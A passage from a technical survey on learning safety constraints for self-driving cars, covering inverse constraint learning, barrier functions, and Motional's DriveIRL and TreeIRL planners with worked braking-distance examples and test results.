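where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the policy and the demonstrator spend in state $s$. If these shares are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the output is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Inside the tube the demonstrator's share is zero and the output is infinite. If only states with an infinite output count as forbidden, the forbidden set is exactly $B$.

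The theorem assumes a perfect solver, a classifier that can represent any function, and exact knowledge of both shares. The demonstrator must also be random enough to eventually visit every state outside the tube, even those a centimetre from its edge. Real drivers avoid such states, and a few hundred recordings will probably contain no example of a state that occurs once in 100,000 steps. The classifier cannot distinguish these rare safe states from states inside the tube. This may partly explain why most methods tested on Liu and colleagues' grid maps forbade far more cells than the true constraint did.

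Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. The car moves forward at a nominal speed of 0.6, and a disturbance of up to 0.6 along each axis pushes it off course. An agile version can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. Both have the same turning-rate limits. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away early.

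About 150 demonstrations came from simulated experts that knew the obstacle's location. For comparison, a numerical solver computed the true tube on a grid of 8 million states. The inferred set resembled the tube for each car, and both the set and the tube were larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to having few start and goal positions, which they limited because each one required training a separate policy. For the agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies commonly used agile systems, which gave the impression that ICRL recovers the failure set.

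### A limit learned from a car and used on a truck

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. The tube inferred from the car therefore begins 25 m before a stationary obstacle. A safety filter with this limit would treat the truck as safe at 30 m, where it can no longer stop in time. Even if the truck brakes fully from there, it hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. If it holds its speed until the filter reacts at 25 m, it hits at 14.1 m/s.

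The truck's limit, by contrast, is safe for the car but too strict. It forbids the car from being 30 m away at 20 m/s, although the car could stop with 5 m to spare. Qadri and colleagues expect the same two problems with their simulated cars. They base this on the shapes of the inferred sets and give no collision counts for policies trained with the other car's constraint.

The harm the wrong limit does depends on how the engineer uses it. Suppose the truck gets a new policy, trained to stay out of the car's tube for the whole drive. If the truck starts braking fully at 30 m, it enters the car's tube half a second later, when it is 20 m away and still travelling at 17.9 m/s. To stay outside the tube until it stops, it must start braking at least 50 m away, its own stopping distance. The new policy would therefore be safe and no more cautious than necessary. The same is true of any vehicle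 that can perform only manoeuvres the original vehicle could also perform. However, the training needs an accurate model of the truck, and the learner may crash many times before it finds this policy. Qadri and colleagues expect violations during this exploration.

An inferred constraint also transfers more safely than a learned penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ICRL with a simpler method that adds a correction to the reward. Suppose close following earned 1 point in the old task and the correction subtracts 2. If a new task offers 3 points for close following, the correction no longer prevents it. Yue and colleagues proved that changes in reward or dynamics can cancel a correction, while an inferred constraint preserves safety where the critical regions of the old and new settings overlap.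 For the truck, the states between 25 and 50 m lie outside that overlap. Inferring a constraint also takes more data, with an upper bound on the number of samples that is larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. With the car and the truck, this gives the car's limit of 25 m, because the car's tube lies inside the truck's. The result approaches the failure set only if one of the vehicles can stop almost at once. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the vehicle. One such feature could be the braking needed to stop, as a share of the vehicle's maximum. At 20 m/s with 30 m left, this share is 0.83 for the car, which can stop in time, and 1.67 for the truck, which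 cannot, so a limit of 1 works for both.

Recovering the tube is an advantage for the original vehicle because the inferred limit already allows for braking. The tube could also speed up policy search. A car 24 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s will crash at least two seconds later if it brakes fully. If only the crash counts as a violation, the learner has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused it. With the tube, the violation occurs as soon as the crash becomes unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of samples needed but did not measure the reduction.

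### What a finite set of demonstrations can certify

Finite data can identify only parts of the unsafe set with certainty. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are known, as is the objective that the demonstrator minimises, such as path length. Any route with a lower objective value that the vehicle could have taken must then break the unknown constraint, since the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. The program generates such routes and looks for unsafe sets that contain at least one state from each route and no demonstrated state.

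A grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the routes that score better than the demonstrated ones reduced them to 3. No further demonstration can distinguish these three, because no better-scoring route passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

If a route scores better than the demonstrated one on the demonstrator's objective, at least one of its states must be unsafe. That state can be identified with certainty only if all the others on the route are known to be safe, which means it is at most one time step away from a safe state. Chou and colleagues therefore proved that a state can be identified as unsafe with certainty only if it lies no farther inside the unsafe set than the system can move in one step. At 20 m/s with ten steps a second, that distance is 2 m, and in continuous time only states on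 the boundary can be identified.

The limited depth does little harm, because a vehicle must cross the edge to reach the interior. Gaps in the edge matter more. If the demonstrator minimises path length, the middle of a long straight wall stays uncertain, because no shorter route cuts through just one state beside it.

The lemma about the tube also implies that demonstrations can never prove that the tube outside the failure set is forbidden, because the failure set alone already explains all safe driving. A program that marks only states proven to be forbidden can therefore find parts of an obstacle but not the braking distance in front of it. This helps with transfer, because an obstacle is in the same place for a car and a truck, and the truck's braking distance follows from its own dynamics.

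Chou and colleagues also recorded people steering around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. Because people do not drive optimally, the program treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost function value was below 90% of the human route's value. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that the route was unsafe fell from 1 to 0. The inferred map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments. Its guarantee was also loose, because the states marked as unsafe could extend beyond the true unsafe set by as far as the car can travel in a whole trajectory, and the longest trajectory lasted 19 seconds.

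Zhang, Chou and colleagues proved a similar result in 2026 for the method in the previous section. If a sequence of actions earns more reward than the demonstrator's, counting the best reward still available afterwards, it must break the constraint at some step. The proof requires a globally optimal demonstrator and the true dynamics, but the method has only a learned model of the dynamics.

In four simulated mazes, the inferred and true unsafe regions had an average intersection over union of 71%, compared with 43% for an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe recordings. A planner using the inferred maps spent 4–9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, but a planner using the true maps also spent up to 6% there, partly because it clipped corners. Zhang and colleagues compared the regions at zero speed, where the tube and the failure set are the same because a stationary vehicle can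 stay where it is. The comparison therefore does not show which of the two the method finds for a moving vehicle.

Marking some states as certainly unsafe does not prove that the others are safe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, instead certify policies as safe, and they don't need to know what the demonstrators wanted. They assume that each unknown rule is an expected constraint that limits a weighted sum of known features. Let $f(\pi_i)$ be the average discounted feature totals of demonstrator $i$. The certified policies are those whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

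$$f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Suppose one driver averages 2 seconds of close following per trip and never speeds, and another never follows closely but averages 4 seconds of speeding. A policy that averages 1 second of close following and 2 seconds of speeding is halfway between them, so it satisfies every limit on a weighted sum of the two times that both drivers satisfy. A policy that averages 2 seconds of close following and 4 seconds of speeding might break one of those limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that the policies whose averages are weighted averages of the drivers' form the largest set certain to be safe, because any policy outside it would violate some constraint consistent with the demonstrations.

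The guarantee covers averages, so it has the weakness of all expected constraints. It also requires accurate estimates of each demonstrator's averages. With five features, three true constraints, 100 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 22,000 drives from each demonstrator to ensure with 95% probability that no constraint is exceeded by more than 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible total for one feature is 10.

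The tests used synthetic demonstrations at a simulated four-way intersection, with features that included crashes, leaving the road and speed. The method consistently gave safe policies and needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the program could not find a policy in the certified set, the car stood still before the intersection. Policies from ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but often broke speed and distance limits.

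The inferred constraints also remained effective when Lindner and colleagues moved them from traffic with very defensive drivers to traffic with very aggressive ones, where exact copies of the demonstrators' policies became unsafe. The program optimised a new policy for the new traffic, as with the retrained truck, and the limits concerned features that mean the same in both settings.

### A neural barrier function from inferred labels

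The tube is the right set to label as unsafe when training a barrier function, because a car outside it can always stay outside. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) obtains these labels from an inferred constraint. It assumes known dynamics and a reference controller that heads for the goal without regard to safety.

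Their program first trains a constraint network to separate the demonstrated states from those that the reference controller reaches when a safety filter corrects it. The filter uses the current constraint, and the program alternates between training the network and running the filtered controller, as in ICRL. The program then runs the reference controller without a filter and labels each state as unsafe if the constraint network's output exceeds a threshold. Finally, it trains a second network, the barrier function, to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition for actions that lead from one safe state to another. At run time, the filter picks the action closest to the reference controller's among those that satisfy this condition.

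Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated systems with simulated experts. The point robot can move in any direction or stop. The car drives at a fixed speed and can avoid a square obstacle only by steering. The table gives the collision rate, then the success rate. For comparison, it includes a barrier trained on the true labels and the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which labels states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

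| System | Inferred labels | True labels | Lindemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% | 0% / 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75.0% / 0% |

The inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones for the car but much worse for the quadrotor, whose state has six variables. Part of the quadrotor's collision rate comes from training the barrier only once, at the end, which Yang and Sibai did to save time. Until then, they used a search over a grid of actions as the filter. When they retrained the barrier in every round, the collision rate fell to 9.3% and training took about a quarter longer.

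The results are also sensitive to the labelling threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai recommend trying several values and keeping the best. Choosing by collision rate requires knowing which states are failures, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify them. The barrier has not been proven valid, and none of the tests included other traffic.

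*Inverse Safety Filtering* by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) reverses the procedure by having a robot infer other robots' constraints from their filtered actions. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible, prove that the inference converges, and test it on four-legged robots.

A barrier trained on inferred labels is also specific to the demonstrator's vehicle. If an engineer trained a barrier for the truck on the car's labels, the network would learn to output a positive value at 20 m/s and 30 m, where the truck cannot brake hard enough to prevent a crash.

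## DriveIRL: filtering trajectories before a learned score chooses

An engineer who knows how hard a vehicle can brake can write its safety limit down directly and use learning for what is harder to specify, such as how early to slow for a queue. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, did this in DriveIRL, a planner that it drove on public roads in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps that the program repeats as the car drives:

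1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories.
2. A safety filter discards those that fail a braking test.
3. A neural network, trained by maximum entropy IRL on human driving, scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Rezaee and Yadmellat had divided the work the other way round, with a hand-written cost and a learned constraint.

### Proposing the trajectories

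The generator takes a range of constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and works out where each would take the car along its planned route. The car is seldom exactly on its lane's centre line, so the generator connects the two with curves of a few fixed turning radii. Every candidate returns to the route, so the planner mostly decides how fast to drive and cannot propose swerving round an obstacle.

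A candidate list this simple might not include good trajectories. To test this, Phan-Minh and colleagues picked the candidate closest to the human driver's path in each six-second scene. The average error of these candidates, which combines distance in metres with a penalty for heading error, was 0.31, compared with 1.22 for the trajectories the network chose. Most of the difference from human driving therefore came from how the network chose among the candidates.

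### One second of driving, then gentle braking

The filter tests a modified version of each candidate. The ego vehicle follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the gap never falls below 1.5 m. Let $d_1$ be the distance the ego vehicle covers in the first second, $v_1$ its speed at the end of that second and $v_f$ the present speed of the car ahead. If the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, the candidate needs a gap of at least

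$$d_1 + \frac{v_1^2}{2 \times 2.5} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 \times 3.5} + 1.5$$

With both cars at 20 m/s and a candidate that holds its speed, the required gap is $20 + 80 - 57.1 + 1.5 \approx 44$ m. The filter also limits the build-up of braking to 3.5 m/s² per second, which adds about 7 m. Without that limit, the required gap at 20 m/s depends on the candidate as follows.

| Acceleration in the first second | Gap needed |
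|---|---|
| Speeding up at 1.5 m/s² | 58 m |
| Constant speed | 44 m |
| Braking at 2.5 m/s² | 24 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 7 m |

At a gap of 30 m, the filter therefore keeps only the candidates that brake at nearly 2 m/s² or harder, and the network chooses among them.

The formula has the same structure as the safe distance derived at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The Mobileye version assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts, whereas DriveIRL uses the candidate trajectory's motion during that second.

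### What the recursive guarantee depends on

Phan-Minh and colleagues call this a "recursive safety guarantee", meaning that a car that has followed the first part of an approved trajectory still has a safe way to continue. They give no proof, but the argument is short. Suppose the ego vehicle has followed an approved candidate for 0.2 s. Following it for the rest of the second and then braking gently would still keep the 1.5 m gap. The planner's new list includes a candidate that brakes at 5 m/s². This candidate keeps the ego vehicle at least as far back at every moment as the old plan would have, so it also passes. DriveIRL doesn't need the stored, verified emergency manoeuvre that Geiger and Straehle's program required, because hard braking is always on the list.

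The argument fails if the car ahead brakes harder than 3.5 m/s². If it brakes at 7 m/s², the gap needed at a constant 20 m/s rises from 44 m to about 73 m. An ego vehicle that started 44 m behind and braked as in the test would hit the stopped car at 11.6 m/s.

The ego vehicle can still avoid a crash in this case by braking harder than it does in the test. After the same one-second delay, braking at 3.9 m/s² would stop it with 1.5 m to spare. Harder braking leaves less margin as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 7 m, where only the hardest-braking candidate passes, the ego vehicle would hit the car ahead at about 7 m/s even if it immediately braked at 5 m/s².

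*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to Mobileye's rules, assumes that the rear car brakes comfortably while the car in front makes an emergency stop, which is roughly the 73 m case. This makes driving slower and more defensive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car prepared for unlimited braking by the car in front would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and they want regulators to set the values. At the 15 m/s speed limit of the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL's filter needs 29 m at constant speed. Assuming braking of 7 m/s² would raise this to 45 m, a gap that other drivers in heavy traffic would probably move into.

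Such a cut-in is the second way the guarantee can break, because the test covers only the vehicle currently ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and a car cuts in 10 m ahead. The hard-braking candidate still passes if that car is also moving at 20 m/s, but at 15 m/s it needs a 32 m gap, so no candidate passes. Phan-Minh and colleagues do not explain what the ego vehicle does in that case.

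The test also has to run until both cars have stopped. An example in Motional's patent application, *Safety Filter for Machine Learning Planners* (2023), uses the same braking figures but covers only six seconds. From 20 m/s, the ego vehicle would still be travelling at 7.5 m/s when the test ended. A gap of 33 m would pass, even though a longer simulation would show a collision at 7 m/s a moment later. Below about 12 m/s, six seconds is long enough, and the ego vehicle exceeded 9.6 m/s in fewer than a fifth of Motional's recorded scenes.

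### Learning the score

The recordings are of skilled human drivers driving Motional's cars in central Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes and kept 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total. They used three fifths for training and the rest for validation and testing. The recordings later became public as part of the nuPlan dataset, according to *DriveIRL*, the published version of the paper (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023).

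For each scene, one candidate serves as the target $\tau^*$. Under the maximum entropy model, its probability is

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \exp r(\tau)}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\mathcal{T}$ the list of candidates. The denominator, the partition function $Z$, has only as many terms as there are candidates, so the program can calculate it exactly. Each scene also has its own sum, so trajectories in a jam never compete with those on an open road, as they did in Fischer and colleagues' importance sampling. Learning becomes a classification problem, with no simulator and no policy to retrain.

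The loss to minimise is

$$-\sum \big(1 - P(\tau^*)\big)^2 \log P(\tau^*)$$

The squared factor, known as focal loss, reduces the influence of scenes that the network already handles well. It cuts a scene's loss from 0.105 to 0.001 when the target has a probability of 0.9, but only from 2.3 to 1.9 when the probability is 0.1. Without it, easy scenes could dominate training, because the car drove straight in 90% of scenes and followed another vehicle closely in only 6%.

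The network scores each candidate trajectory using six features. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the features one at a time and tested the planner in simulation without the safety filter. With all six features, the collision rate was 0.001.

| Feature | Content | Collision rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Seconds until a predicted collision, up to 4, at several points on the trajectory | 0.055 |
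| Car ahead | Gap, both speeds and their difference | 0.004 |
| Jerk | Largest value on the trajectory | 0.001 |
| Sideways acceleration | Largest value on the trajectory | 0.005 |
| Past driving | The last second of driving joined to the candidate | 0.005 |
| Speed limit | Speed relative to the limit | 0.002 |

The time to collision depends on a simple forecast, in which other cars follow a standard car-following formula and pedestrians keep their speed and direction.

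The network gives each feature a score $y_i$ between −1 and 1 that also depends on the other features. The reward is the sum of these scores with learned weights, $r = \sum_i w_i y_i$, so a poor time to collision can lower it only by a limited amount. The learned score therefore only penalizes a predicted collision, which the filter treats as a hard constraint.

### Safe targets and safe choices in simulation

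The human driver's own path is not on the list of candidates, so the target is the candidate closest to it. That candidate can be unsafe even if the human drove safely. Suppose the driver stops 2 m behind another car, and the two nearest candidates stop 2.5 m past that point and 3 m short of it. The first is closer, so it becomes the target even though it hits the other car.

Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore exclude possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the target. When they kept those candidates, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, or from one scene to about 36 of the 1,000 tested if the rate counts each scene once. The recorded driving was safe, but converting it into one of the planner's limited list of candidates introduced the danger.

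A separate test on 3,000 scenes measured the effect of the filter at run time. Each drive lasted ten seconds, with the other traffic replayed from logs. Only collisions with a vehicle in front counted, because replayed cars behind the ego vehicle cannot brake for it. The intelligent driver model is the car-following formula that also supplies the forecasts. Higher scores are better for comfort and progress, and error is again the distance from the human's path with a heading penalty.

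| Planner | Collision rate | Within 1.5 m of the car ahead | Comfort | Progress | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 |

The filter slightly reduced both comfort and progress, although Phan-Minh and colleagues write that it works "without compromising comfort". It also made the driving a little more like the human's. Geiger and Straehle's safety layer made driving less like the human's on highD, probably because it accounted for the worst case and not just for moderate braking.

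The collision rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001, or from about nine scenes to three, which is too few to measure the filter's effect precisely. Even the lower rate is one collision in about 2.8 hours of simulated driving. The simulation exaggerates some dangers because the replayed traffic never makes room for the car, but it also resets the car to a human driver's state every ten seconds, before errors can accumulate.

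The run-time filter had less to correct because the network had already learned from filtered targets. The changes from 0.036 to 0.001 and from 0.003 to 0.001 come from different sets of scenes, so they can't show exactly how much each filtering step contributed, but they suggest that filtering the targets mattered more. In their racing experiment, Cao and Borrelli also found a large benefit from applying safety corrections during training.

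Training on the recorded states alone would also have exposed the planner to compounding error, so Phan-Minh and colleagues randomly shifted the car's starting position (typically by about a metre), heading and speed. Without these shifts, the collision rate was 0.005 instead of 0.001, and the car came within 1.5 m of the car ahead more than three times as often.

### Sixteen miles on the Strip

In 2022 Motional tested the planner on the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, with no takeovers for undesired behaviour. The other takeovers were mandatory, in places such as construction zones and bus stops, so the autonomous miles leave out some of the harder parts of the route.

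The two takeovers are weak evidence about the filter's effect. If it had none, each takeover would still have had a 56% chance of falling in the unfiltered miles, because more miles were driven without the filter, and there would have been a 31% chance that both did. A drive of 6.9 miles without a takeover is also compatible with a true rate of one every 2.3 miles. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later provided better evidence, reporting a safety takeover every 1.43 miles without the filter and every 6.76 miles with it, over 152 miles in total.

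Takeovers also may not predict crashes reliably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the number of takeovers depends on how difficult the roads are, and that near misses may not predict the rare, difficult cases in which crashes happen. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, a car would need to drive some 30 million miles to show that it matches this rate, and it would have to start again if its planning software changed.

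In one of Motional's videos, a car cuts in so sharply that the planner fails to handle it and the operator has to take over. In another, the planner handles a sharp cut-in at 10.5 m/s.

### Replacing a finished plan

A year before DriveIRL, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) put the safety check after the learned decision. The team at Woven Planet, then Toyota's self-driving division, trained a network on 300 hours of human driving to output a single trajectory. A fallback layer checks whether the car can physically follow that trajectory, whether it obeys traffic rules and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates simple alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. The car then follows the safe alternative closest to the rejected trajectory.

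SafetyNet and DriveIRL can respond differently to the same danger. Suppose a plan would end 1 m too close to a stopped bus, and there are two safe alternatives, one that brakes late and hard and one that brakes early and smoothly. SafetyNet selects the alternative nearest to the rejected plan, probably the late braking. DriveIRL's network scores both and can score the smoother stop higher, which is the one the human drivers would prefer.

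SafetyNet has the advantage that its network isn't limited to a hand-written list. On the road, it merged and steered around parked cars, maneuvers that DriveIRL's generator could not propose.

In simulations where other cars could brake for the ego vehicle, the layer changed the results as follows.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
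| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer in SafetyNet prevented 95% of collisions but made the driving more hesitant. It also kept collisions low for networks trained on less than 50 hours of data, so most of the safety came from the layer. In DriveIRL, by contrast, the learned score already avoided most collisions before the filter acted. SafetyNet's network often cut corners or got the size of large vehicles wrong. The layer also failed to prevent some failures, for example when the car was already close to the lane line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

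Over more than 150 miles of driving in central San Francisco, the fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how often the safety drivers intervened. In *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, Niendorf and Agon announced that Woven Planet had made its machine-learned planner the default on its cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

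Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes a later Motional planner in which one network proposes a small set of trajectories, an optimisation program adds more, and a learned ranking model chooses among them. Motional trains the planner over several simulated steps at a time, so that training includes the consequences of the planner's own errors. The company also uses reinforcement learning with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

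## TreeIRL: tree search combined with a learned score

DriveIRL's network can choose only among the trajectories its generator produces. Most of these brake or accelerate too much for the situation, and sometimes the safety filter rejects them all. In September 2025, Tomov and colleagues at Motional replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the most promising ones. Their planner, TreeIRL, still uses a network trained by maximum entropy IRL on human driving to make the final choice.

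### One planning cycle

The search controls only the ego vehicle's speed. It assumes that the vehicle stays on the centre line of its lane, so a state contains little more than the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, the speed limit, and any point where the ego vehicle must stop, such as a red light. For each half second of the plan, the search picks one of five values for the jerk: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s³. An eight-second plan therefore has 16 choices and about 153 billion possible sequences. The program has time for 400 iterations, and in simulation more iterations brought little improvement.

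A planning cycle has five steps:

1. A prediction network forecasts the paths of other road users for the next eight seconds, and the program keeps only the most probable forecast.
2. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences, starting from the present state.
3. The program goes through the tree, taking the most visited branches first, until it has 100 sequences. It extends any that are too short with the intelligent driver model.
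4. The IRL network scores the 100 candidates, and the highest score wins.
5. A smoothing program adjusts the winner so that the car can follow it.

The planner is meant to repeat this at least ten times a second.

At every state on its way down the tree, the search takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \sum_{b} N(s,b)}{1 + N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ in earlier iterations and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried. Suppose the search has passed through a state 35 times. It has held the speed 24 times, with an average reward of −0.10, and braked gently 3 times, with an average of −0.20. Holding the speed gets $-0.10 + 0.24 = 0.14$ and gentle braking gets $-0.20 + 0.60 = 0.40$, so the search gives gentle braking another try despite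 its lower average.

When the search reaches a new state, a car-following formula called the intelligent driver model simulates the rest of the eight seconds, and the result updates the average for every action that led there. Tomov and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning to guide the search. A search that used this policy throughout took 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 0.01 seconds with the formula. The policy also drove too cautiously, because its input included only the car directly ahead and it had to allow for others appearing without warning. The search, by contrast, uses the forecast, so it can slow down for a car that is still in the next lane but about to cut in.

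The scoring network learned from 1,360 hours of expert human driving. Training works as in DriveIRL, except that the program gives more weight to the early part of the trajectory when it picks the target, because the human may later react to something unforeseeable, such as a light turning green. Matching the human's speed also counts five times as much as in DriveIRL.

### Why safety is a cost and not a constraint

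An engineer wrote the rewards for the search by hand. Leaving out a few smaller terms, the cost of each half-second step is

$$0.05\,j^2 + 0.2\,a^2 + 0.1\,|v_{\max} - v| + 10\,(v - v_f)^2\,\mathbf{1}[g \le 0] + 10\,(2 - g)^2\,\mathbf{1}[0 < g < 2]$$

where $j$ is the jerk, $a$ the acceleration, $v_{\max}$ the speed limit, $v$ and $v_f$ the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, and $g$ the gap between them in metres. The last two terms are the costs of a collision and of insufficient clearance. Similar terms apply to red lights.

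When the car hits the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of 5 m/s, the collision term is 250 for each step. Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² adds only 9.8, so the search will nearly always select braking. But at a relative speed of 1 m/s, the collision term is only 10, barely more than the term for half a second of full braking. The collision term is a penalty because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

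The cost has an advantage over a filter when every available action ends in a collision. A filter rejects them all, but the cost still ranks them by the square of the impact speed and so favours the crash with the lowest impact speed.

The search can also miss a safe plan. The program divides all costs by 30, so an action whose first simulated continuation ends in a crash at 5 m/s loses more than 8 points. The bonus for rarely tried actions stays below 3 over 400 iterations, so unless the alternatives look just as bad, the search never tries that action again, even if harder braking later would have prevented the crash. The choice of continuation therefore matters a lot. In simulation, continuing with the intelligent driver model gave better results than continuing at constant speed, probably in part because the model brakes for the car ahead.

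The program also does not check the finished list. It selects candidates by how often the search visited them, although Tomov and colleagues describe the candidates as safe. The scoring network then ranks them without using the search's costs. Because the network learned from collision-free targets, it should seldom choose a candidate that leads to a crash, but no rule prevents it from doing so.

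The limit on jerk adds a different risk, because the planner needs 3.5 seconds to go from steady driving to maximum braking. At 15 m/s, the car would take about 39 m to stop, compared with 16 m if it braked at 7 m/s² immediately. Emergencies therefore require another system. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes automatic emergency braking that runs alongside the main driving program, with its own sensors and control hardware.

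### Cut-ins in simulation

Tomov and colleagues first tested the planners in 7,051 simulated 20-second scenes from Las Vegas, with the other traffic replayed from logs. The collision rate was 0.01 for search alone, TreeIRL, and DriveIRL with and without its filter, so they looked separately at 134 scenes in which another car abruptly cuts in close ahead. This version of DriveIRL is newer than the 2022 one and has a different fixed generator and more training data.

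In the table, comfort is the share of drives whose acceleration, jerk and turning stayed within limits derived from human driving. The time gap is the shortest projected time to a collision, and error is the average distance from the human's trajectory.

| Planner | Collision rate | Comfort | Time gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.72 s | 6.60 m |
| DriveIRL | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.67 s | 5.50 m |
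| DriveIRL with filter | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.02 s | 3.30 m |
| TreeIRL | 0.19 | 0.87 | 1.01 s | 5.28 m |

TreeIRL had about four more collisions than DriveIRL with the filter, a difference too small to show which is safer. Both had roughly half as many collisions as the other two planners. DriveIRL with the filter also stayed closest to the human's path, but a quarter of its drives exceeded the comfort limits, compared with 13% for TreeIRL.

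The harsh braking comes from filtering a list with few suitable candidates. Suppose a car cuts in and braking at 2 m/s² would restore a safe gap, but the nearest candidates brake at 1 and 4 m/s². The filter rejects the gentler one, leaving only 4 m/s² for the network to select, even if human drivers wouldn't brake that way. The tree search proposes many slightly different ways of slowing down, so the network can select a smooth one.

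A second simulator, which ran the car's complete software in 717 difficult scenes, showed the same effect. Replayed cars hit filtered DriveIRL from behind in 28% of drives, compared with 16–19% for the other planners. These collisions mainly show how often the planner slowed down more than the human had.

On cut-ins, search alone had about 42 collisions and TreeIRL about 25. Both used the same search, so the learned score must have prevented many collisions, perhaps because human drivers start slowing earlier than the hand-written costs require. This fits poorly with Tomov and colleagues' suggestion to think of the search as providing safety and the learned score as providing comfort.

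### The road test

The four planners drove 536 miles on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. The takeover counts below are calculated from the miles per event that Tomov and colleagues report. "Other" covers takeovers outside the three categories they name.

| Planner | Miles | Miles per safety takeover | Takeovers | Car following | Traffic lights | Cut-ins | Other |
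|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

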